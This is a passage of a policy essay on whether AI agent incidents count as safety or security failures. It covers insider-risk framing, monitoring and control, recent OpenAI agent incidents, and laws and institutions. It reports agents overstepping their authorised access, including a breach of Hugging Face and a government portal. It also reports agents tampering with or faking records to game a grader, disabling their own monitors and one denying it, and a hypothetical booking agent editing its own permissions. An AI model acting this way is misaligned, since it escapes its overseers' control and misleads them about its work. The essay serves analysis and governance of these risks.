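Shah and colleagues stress that the areas don't cover everything and that they overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it escape, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The researchers would then use measures from both areas.

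For mistakes, they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, gradual introduction and separate programs that check each action, works well. For misalignment, they propose two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that doesn't pursue misaligned goals, and in case that fails, they also monitor the model and restrict its access, as a security team would with an employee it didn't trust.

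These two lines of defence can interfere with each other. If developers train a model to avoid setting off the monitor, it may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it, and the monitor would then raise fewer warnings even though the model was no better. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid using the monitor's warnings in training. This is a good reason to keep the two kinds of measure separate even if one department is responsible for both.

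Their answer seems the most practical of the three, because people can respond to a case without first settling what it really is. But they still have to tell misalignment from mistakes, which means finding out what the AI knew.

### How far the comparison with human insiders holds

Terry Childs, one of Pistillo and colleagues' examples, was a network engineer with legitimate control over San Francisco's network. In 2008 he refused to give his managers the passwords, saying he was protecting the network from people who weren't competent to run it. His reasons hardly mattered to the city, which couldn't manage its own network. An employer can guard against this by making sure that no one has sole control and by keeping a way to withdraw anyone's access. Both precautions would work just as well for an AI booking agent.

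Deterrence carries over less well from human insiders to AI agents. A human may hold back for fear of prison or of losing a job, but an AI agent has no career to protect. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 provides some evidence about whether other penalties deter agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the records of about 1,300 of the agents involved. Two of the researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

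The agents expected an automatic grader to read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the records instead of giving up cheating. Some also volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own attempt at the task, so that the others could learn from the result.

Penalties did have some effect, though. One agent abandoned a risky experiment because it might have kept the agent from passing. But a penalty can deter an agent only if the agent still has something to gain by behaving well, and many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they had little to lose by cheating.

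Another difference is that an organisation can run thousands of copies of one AI. Suppose a dangerous change needs two people's approval, and one employee in 1,000 would approve it dishonestly. If the two are independent, both will be dishonest only once in a million cases. If the organisation replaces them with two copies of an AI that is as likely to be dishonest as an employee, and the copies always behave alike, the risk rises to one in 1,000, the same as with a single approver.

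Real copies can behave nearly alike. Of 533 agents in contact with one another during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in and a few refused. Wijk and colleagues faced the same problem in their own work. They had too many records to read without AI, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it lied to them, but couldn't rule it out.

Having copies also gives employers an advantage. Testers can put a model through the same temptation a thousand times to see how often it gives in, which nobody can do with an employee. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this kind of test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. An employer can learn far more from results like this than from a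 background check, as long as the model doesn't behave better because it recognises the test.

Finally, whether an agent is an insider depends on the organisation. OpenAI's agents were insiders at OpenAI but outsiders at Hugging Face, which had never given them access. An insider-risk programme at OpenAI might have protected both companies, whereas one at Hugging Face would have monitored the wrong actors.

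### Whether an adversary needs intentions

Defenders can plan for a model that acts against them without deciding whether it has a mind. Calling the model an adversary would require that decision if an adversary must look for weaknesses deliberately and doing so implies a mind. Doctors plan for bacteria to evolve resistance to antibiotics without supposing that bacteria intend anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argued that the best way to predict a chess computer's next move is to treat it as wanting to win, whatever is going on inside it.

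Shah and colleagues write that "The AI is an adversary" in cases of misalignment, but they use "knowingly" very loosely. They apply the word to a bias that a model learned as a kind of instinct, and to cases where training led the model to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. On this reading, calling the AI an adversary is mainly advice about which defences to use.

A misaligned agent also has a different goal from an ordinary attacker. The attacker chooses the action *x* that causes the greatest loss, *L*(*x*), whereas the misaligned agent chooses the action that best serves its own aim, *R*(*x*), and causes loss as a side effect.

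Suppose the booking agent's aim is to fix the double-booking. If it asks staff for permission and waits, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, because they often forget to answer. If it changes its own permissions, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. It could also delete the whole rota, which would do the most damage but fix nothing. An attacker would choose that option, while a misaligned agent would change its permissions. If the hospital starts answering promptly enough that asking works 97 per cent of the time, the agent will ask, but the attacker will still delete the rota.

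Giving a misaligned agent an acceptable way to finish or give up can therefore work better than adding another barrier. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks in the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise a broken or impossible task and to stop safely or ask for help, which would make little sense as a remedy for an agent intent on sabotage.

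The word "adversary" is useful if it reminds people to expect the agent to search for weaknesses, but misleading if it suggests that the agent wants to do harm or that the people who trained it are less responsible for what it does.

### What the hospital should find out about version (c)

Version (c) can't be a security failure by Lin and colleagues' definitions, because no person attacked anything. It is doubtful as a safety failure too, since the patients were better off. The insider definition fits better, because the agent used its authorised access to the software to weaken one of the hospital's safeguards, and any good intentions it had make no difference.

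Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, the case is either a mistake or misalignment. The staff had told the agent not to change its permissions, so it looks like misalignment. But agents can lose track of instructions during long jobs. If the agent no longer had the instruction when it opened the file, it may have made a mistake, like a new employee who had never read the rules.

The IT staff can investigate this without a theory of the agent's mind. They could make a copy of the booking system, move the permissions file out of reach, remind the agent of the rule and ask it to fix the same fault. If it reports that it needs permission, ordinary precautions against mistakes may be enough. If it looks for another way to reach the rota, the staff should plan as they would for an intruder. They should repeat the test many times, because the agent may ask for permission in some runs and not in others.

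Meanwhile, they should move the real file, which is sensible under any of the three answers. They should also tell the supplier, because only the supplier can change how it trains the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the tests. It ran tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

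The agents mostly wanted to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues used an AI tool to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the automatic grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could have more than one motive, and the researchers didn't have time to check the classifications closely. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but both accounts describe cheating, and neither found that the agents intended to damage Hugging Face.

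Many agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The agents gained nothing from the attack. They thought the grader would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's grader checked only the answer, which most of them already had.

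The attack did limited harm. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. The agents also gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says this didn't affect customer data.

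When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it didn't know whose AI agents were responsible. It treated the incident as an attack and reported it to law enforcement. On 20 July, an automatically generated OECD database entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), attributed the breach to "malfunction or misuse", which covers almost any cause. OpenAI announced the next day that the agents were its own. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, later called the incident an "accidental cyberattack", which describes it rather well despite sounding contradictory.

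The classification barely affected what Hugging Face had to do. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, as it would have done after an attack by criminals. The classification mattered much more to OpenAI, which also had to find out why its models behaved like this.

An earlier episode shows what can happen when a company fixes a security weakness but not its agents' tendency to look for weaknesses. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages since May, and on 4 July their activity crashed an internal service. The security team blocked a route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July agents had found a new way to communicate. One team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July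 outage didn't know how significant it was.

Monitoring, like better training, could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later found that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence for Shah and colleagues' answer, because training and containment failed separately, and fixing either might have stopped the attack. OpenAI's response covered both, with stricter isolation and monitoring as well as changes to training.

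Misalignment is a better label for this case than structural risk, although the agents' influence on one another makes it look partly structural. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. But Shah and colleagues reserve the structural category for harm that changing one system's alignment wouldn't have prevented. Nearly all these agents were copies of one model, so changing that model might well have prevented the harm.

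SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the connection, but saw its models' activity on a wiki as another instance of misalignment. OpenAI said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment. Until there is one, a company may have much more freedom over when to disclose an event if it calls the event misalignment rather than a security incident.

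### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the agency responsible on 10 September. Its review found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records.

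Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task and gained access to both public and non-public data. The task suggests that the agent only wanted better statistics, but it doesn't settle whether the agent recognised that some of the files were off limits. The case is misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense if the agent did recognise this, and a mistake if it didn't.

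The headlines suggest different answers. Health Tech World's uses the word "hacks" for what the agent did to the portal, while EconoTimes' refers only to "access". iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* uses a word people normally apply to spies. A reader who saw only one of these would get a definite idea of what the agent was doing.

The agent's state of mind was a secondary matter for the Australian government. An outside party had read files without permission, which is a loss of confidentiality whether the agent knew it or not. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

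### The weakened monitors

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing internal coding work had weakened the systems that monitored them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes both cases. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

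In both cases, the harm was to oversight. OpenAI didn't rate either case among its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), but it had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off. Little happened if harm means only people getting hurt, but a security team would count two failed safeguards, because safeguards are among the things it has to protect.

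OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring, and says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The first case may have an innocent explanation. The agent had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app, and it may have taken this too literally and treated the alerts as messages it had to prevent.

The second case is harder to excuse because of the denial, which ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports. But the denial may not have been a lie. Models sometimes describe their own work wrongly, and this agent may have dropped the monitor without recognizing what it was.

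Testers could help decide between the explanations by giving the agent the same copying job many times, sometimes with a monitor in the code and sometimes with a harmless component that was equally awkward to copy. If the agent dropped the monitor in 12 of 100 copies and the harmless component in 11 of 100, it would probably be careless. If the figures were 12 and 1, the testers would have good reason to suspect that it was evading the monitor. They would have to disguise the test well, since an agent that recognised it might copy both faithfully.

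### Sorting the cases

None of these cases is a loss of control under the definition in either edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, because people could still stop the agents without unacceptable losses. None meets the condition in California's law either, because nobody died or was injured. The second column of the table shows which other definitions would count them. The "safety" column shows whether there was unintended harm. In the "security" column, an AI can count as an attacker. If only people could, every entry there would be "no".

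| Case | Loss of control | Safety failure | Security failure | Insider risk | Fact that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version (c) | Hawley-Blumenthal bill; EU code, read literally | Doubtful, as patients gained | Yes, if it knew the rule | Yes | Whether it looks for another way once the file is out of reach |
| Hugging Face | The same two; arguably the Institute for Security and Technology's, as nobody can undo the exposure of private data | Yes | Yes | For OpenAI, but not for Hugging Face | Whether the agents knew it was out of bounds, and many did |
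| Medicare portal | The bill and the code, if the agent went beyond its instructions | Yes | Yes, if it knowingly passed a restriction | Not for the Australian government | Whether it recognised that the files were restricted |
| Alerts switched off | The bill; the code, read literally | Only if weaker oversight counts as harm | No, if it misread its instructions | Yes | Whether it took the alerts for forbidden messages |
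| Monitor removed | The bill; the code, read literally | Only if weaker oversight counts as harm | Yes, if it was evading the monitor | Yes | Whether it drops monitors more often than other awkward code |

The classification in every row depends on what the agent registered or what it would do in a slightly different situation. Investigators can determine this only if somebody has kept the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the organisations using their agents retain certain information for investigators.

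Its list of possible causes covers the system, its surroundings and the agent's errors, so investigators can begin before anyone decides whether the agent was an adversary.

The agent's own records may not be enough. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the records they examined contained entries that agents had faked. These were small, obvious tests aimed at the automatic grader rather than people, but a subtler fake might have escaped notice. The hospital should therefore keep the booking agent's logs where the agent can't edit them, unlike the permissions file, which it could edit.

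## Assigning safety and security in laws and institutions

Governments mostly have to assign responsibility for safety and security in advance, because a law, a budget or a public body needs a stated remit, whereas a hospital can decide case by case which department looks into an incident. Some governments have kept safety and security apart and others have joined them, and each approach has drawbacks.

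### Separate regimes for nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has treated safety and security separately for decades. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident. Under it, they report on the safety of their nuclear power plants and question one another's reports at regular meetings. A different treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, covers theft and, since an amendment took effect in 2016, sabotage of nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency also publishes separate series of standards for safety and security.

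The main advantage of separate regimes is that each can have its own rules about secrecy. An operator should report a failed pump to everyone else who uses that type of pump, but should tell very few people about a gap in the fence until it is repaired. If one treaty had covered both, governments might have kept pump failures secret too.

The drawback is that two sets of experts make plans for the same building. In 2010 the International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the agency, examined this problem in *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants*. Some features serve both purposes. The containment building around a reactor, for instance, keeps radioactive material in after an accident and makes it harder for attackers to reach the reactor. But barriers that delay intruders can also delay staff responding to an accident. The group wanted the two sides to coordinate.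 The Fukushima disaster a year later strengthened its case, because the tsunami damaged the reactors by cutting off the power for cooling, which a saboteur could also try to do. At a summit in Seoul in 2012, national leaders agreed that countries should design and manage safety and security measures coherently.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already made coordination compulsory in 2009. Before a power plant changes its security arrangements, it must check that the change won't harm safety, and vice versa. For example, before putting up a new fence, it must check that fire engines can still get through. This is much easier than merging two professions, but it works partly because power plants change slowly. A supplier might update the hospital's booking agent every week, and the safety and security departments would then have to confer every week.

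### Separate headings for AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also treats safety and security separately. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe" and "secure and resilient". A safe system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. Companies using the framework evaluate the two separately, though NIST warns that they may have to trade one characteristic off against another.

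The framework's description of "safe" includes the ability to shut a system down or step in when it goes wrong. In the hospital, the off switch would therefore be a safety measure, and the permissions file, which prevents unauthorised access, would be a security measure. One evaluator could approve the switch and another the file without either asking whether an agent that can edit its own permissions could also give itself access to the switch.

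American research funders have separated safety from security more sharply. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems excluded work on defending them against adversaries, as Qi and colleagues noted. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had started a programme with nearly the opposite focus, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which paid for defences against inputs designed to fool a model. Narrow programmes like these can choose reviewers who know the subject. But a proposal to study agents that get around their own restrictions, as in version (c), fits neither programme very well. It involves no outsider trying to deceive the model, and a reviewer at the foundation might have seen the word "adversary" and assumed the proposal was for the excluded security work.

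### One chapter for both

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers safety and security in a single chapter, which applies only to developers of the most capable models. Eight of the chapter's ten commitments, including those on identifying risks and deciding whether they are acceptable, don't distinguish between safety and security, but the fifth and sixth do.

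| | Safety mitigations | Security mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| What they guard against | Harm that the model could do | Theft of the model, or access to it without permission |
| Examples | Filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, releasing it in stages | Encrypting the model, vetting staff, confining the model to a sandbox |
| Part played by adversaries | The measures must withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks | The developer must state which attackers it means to withstand, including insiders |

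The code divides the work by the direction of harm. If it divided the work by intent, as Lin and colleagues do, resisting jailbreaks would belong in the last column.

It also counts AI models among the insiders. Developers have to guard against a model that copies itself out of their systems or sabotages their work, much as Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to do. Loss of control is one of the four risks that the safety mitigations have to reduce, so the same danger falls under both safety and security. Each developer has to cover both in one document, so at least somebody has the job of making them fit together.

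However, a developer can skip the security commitment for any model less capable than one the public can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but less sense for sabotage, because a model can damage its developer's systems whether or not a better one is freely available. The safety commitment still applies, so the gap is only partial. It exists because the code groups two rather different dangers under "security", while the exemption was designed for theft.

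Combining safety and security in one chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice doesn't seem to have deterred companies from signing it. xAI signed that chapter but declined the other two, on transparency and copyright.

The *International AI Safety Report* goes further and uses "safety" for all the risks it covers. Both editions sort these risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, so their advice on AI safety also covers criminal use of AI. They class loss of control as a malfunction. That is reasonable for an agent that has learned the wrong goal, but "malfunction" hardly suggests that the agent may look for ways around countermeasures.

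### The institutes that changed their names

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, but that it would focus on protecting people from those who would use AI against them. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse, and the government said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

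The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warns of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". The harms still in the institute's remit (biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse) each have a clear perpetrator, whereas an AI that malfunctions while running an electricity grid does not. The article compares this focus to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. It suggests that the change happened because governments increasingly see technology as a form of national power, and because some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a partisan subject. It advises American policymakers that they can copy the name as long as their own institute keeps working on faults as well as misuse.

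In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre would focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would assess foreign AI systems.

That September, CAISI reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them, as in version (b). CAISI's idea of security also covers at least some failures without a perpetrator. When it asked the public for advice on securing AI agents in January 2026, its list of concerns included models that threaten security with no attacker involved, because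 they exploit loopholes in their instructions or pursue misaligned goals.

The British institute still studies loss of control. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, it published RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents have the skills to copy themselves onto other computers. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with £15 million. In November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, the letter said there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety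 methods.

Other British security bodies have taken an interest in failures without a perpetrator. In a speech quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing, the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, said that AI might never "mean" to harm anybody but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm it could cause. He expected MI5 and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about this.

The critics' fear has therefore not come true for loss of control, but it came true immediately for bias, which the government openly dropped. If a diagnostic tool works badly for older women, some other body now has to deal with it.

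The UK AI Security Institute's lack of legal power probably limits it more than its name does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But it can't compel companies to hand over their models, so it relies on their goodwill, an arrangement Cavanaugh and Camilleri think is under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

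Combining safety and security can also make it hard to see what a government is paying for. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That figure doesn't show how much of the money was for research on loss of control.

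### Reporting incidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and two standards bodies are considering building on it. The blog post *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same* explains why the same form doesn't suit every incident.

Suppose a camera doesn't recognise people with certain facial features as human. A report should record who was harmed and how. But if the camera is used to guard a house, a burglar might alter his face to avoid detection. Investigators would then want to know how easy and how well known the trick is, how common the camera is, and whether other products share its components. The framework doesn't include these questions, and some of the answers would have to stay confidential until the manufacturer had fixed the fault.

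The opposite mistake is to ask everyone who reports an incident for the details that security specialists want. Someone reporting that a robot crushed a worker's hand shouldn't have to answer questions about an attack when there wasn't one, and the important facts might get lost among the irrelevant ones.

As a remedy, the post suggests either adding questions to the framework that apply only to security incidents, or having organisations flag these incidents and send them through a separate process. The first option seems better for AI agents, because people often don't know at the start which kind of incident they have. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know at first whose agents had broken in. It could have answered the extra questions as it learned more, whereas with separate processes somebody would have had to notice that the report was in the wrong one.

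Existing and proposed rules differ in what they count and how fast they want to hear about it:

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
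| California's Senate Bill 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Serious attack on an essential service | 24 hours |

The EU code sets a shorter deadline for reporting a breach than for reporting a death, presumably because an intruder may still be inside the system and other people can protect themselves if they know quickly.

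The British bill covers health services, and the Prime Minister's Office describes its reporting duty as applying to attacks. On that description, the hospital might have to report version (b) within 24 hours but not version (a). This difference makes sense if the aim is to warn other hospitals about an attacker, but it would leave badly incomplete figures on how often AI agents harm patients.

California's law uses "safety" broadly. Its list of critical safety incidents includes the theft of a model if the theft leads to death or injury, though most people would call that a security incident. This breadth didn't help when OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026, because the law sets such a high bar for harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.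 Even when a developer has to report an incident, it must tell the state, not the public. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so a hacked company may have to inform people even though the company whose agents hacked it doesn't. The EU code counts serious breaches that injure nobody, so it would probably treat the hack as reportable, if the code applies to a research model that the developer never meant to release.

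### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than its AI law. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains the two claims.

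The complaint's first claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring. In California, a public nuisance is roughly something that harms a considerable number of people or interferes with their use of property, such as a factory that fouls a town's air. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports Bonta's view that such testing could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

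The second claim is that OpenAI misled people. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them, and the state says neither was true.

OpenAI could have breached both of these duties whether the hack was a safety failure or a security failure. This helps the state, because officials and the company describe the event differently. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls the events "Cybersecurity Incidents". *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office), on behalf of 15 states, calls the hack a "security breach". OpenAI's spokesperson spoke of "misaligned model activity". Bonta referred to both safety and security in a newsletter, accusing the company of putting growth "ahead of safety" and of failing to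 keep its models "secure" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The complaint does not accept the agents' independence as an excuse for OpenAI. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. Qi and colleagues suggested that a court might hold a company less responsible if a user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards. A company will find it harder to make that argument when the intruder is its own software.

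The state also says that OpenAI admitted it "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It isn't clear whether that was OpenAI's phrase or the state's summary. By the definition in either edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the number would almost certainly be zero, since people regained control each time without excessive difficulty or harm. The state must mean something closer to the definition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, under which breaking the operator's rules is enough to count as a loss of control. A reader who applied the report's definition to the complaint's figure would think the incidents were much more serious than they were.

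California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. It would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, but $2.5 billion if each of a million misled users did.

The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

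General laws like these can cover events that a more specific law would miss because nobody foresaw them. But they work slowly, and the state learns little in the meantime. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, two months after the hack, and complains that he received mostly blog posts, public information and redacted documents. A reporting law that covered the hack would have required at least some account of it within days or weeks.

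### Britain's call for humans to keep control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must "always retain control over AI systems". Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office lists them:

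1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The office calls this an agreement on AI safety, and the AI Security Institute will provide the standards. The plan covers control under the first guardrail and misuse separately under the fourth.

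The first guardrail is the closest to a definition of control. It has three parts: the AI tracks people's wishes, people can monitor it, and they can intervene. These correspond to three of Nyholm's five aspects. The last two are close to the definition of control in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, and the first adds alignment.

That addition creates a problem. The institute had told Burnham the day before that there are no known methods for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If that is right, nobody can guarantee the first part for today's models. If control requires all three parts, people can't be sure they have it now, so they can hardly "retain" it. The principle makes more sense if control means being able to notice and step in, with alignment as a further aim.

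The hospital would do badly even on this narrower reading. In version (c), the staff could have stepped in at any time, but they couldn't tell that anything was wrong because the agent reported only that it had fixed the double-booking.

The guardrail also requires only that people *can* notice and step in. Staff who approve the agent's changes without reading them still have that ability, so they satisfy the guardrail even though they are passively losing control. Burnham's main worry, AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, could come about in much the same way. The researchers might all still have the power to stop the process without any of them following it closely enough to know when to.

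It is also unclear who counts as "people". Burnham says elected governments should shape the future of AI, but a developer could satisfy the first guardrail by being able to step in itself, even if its customers or a parliament could not. Independent checks would help only if the experts could require developers to show them the models, a power that Britain's institute lacks.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, points out that Britain will need the US and China to join. They may be more willing to sign if the Compact leaves "control" undefined, but each government could then decide for itself whether it was complying. The institute has promised details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. To be useful, the standards would have to specify how quickly people must be able to notice a problem and how reliably they must be able to intervene, because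 no test can show that people will "always" succeed.
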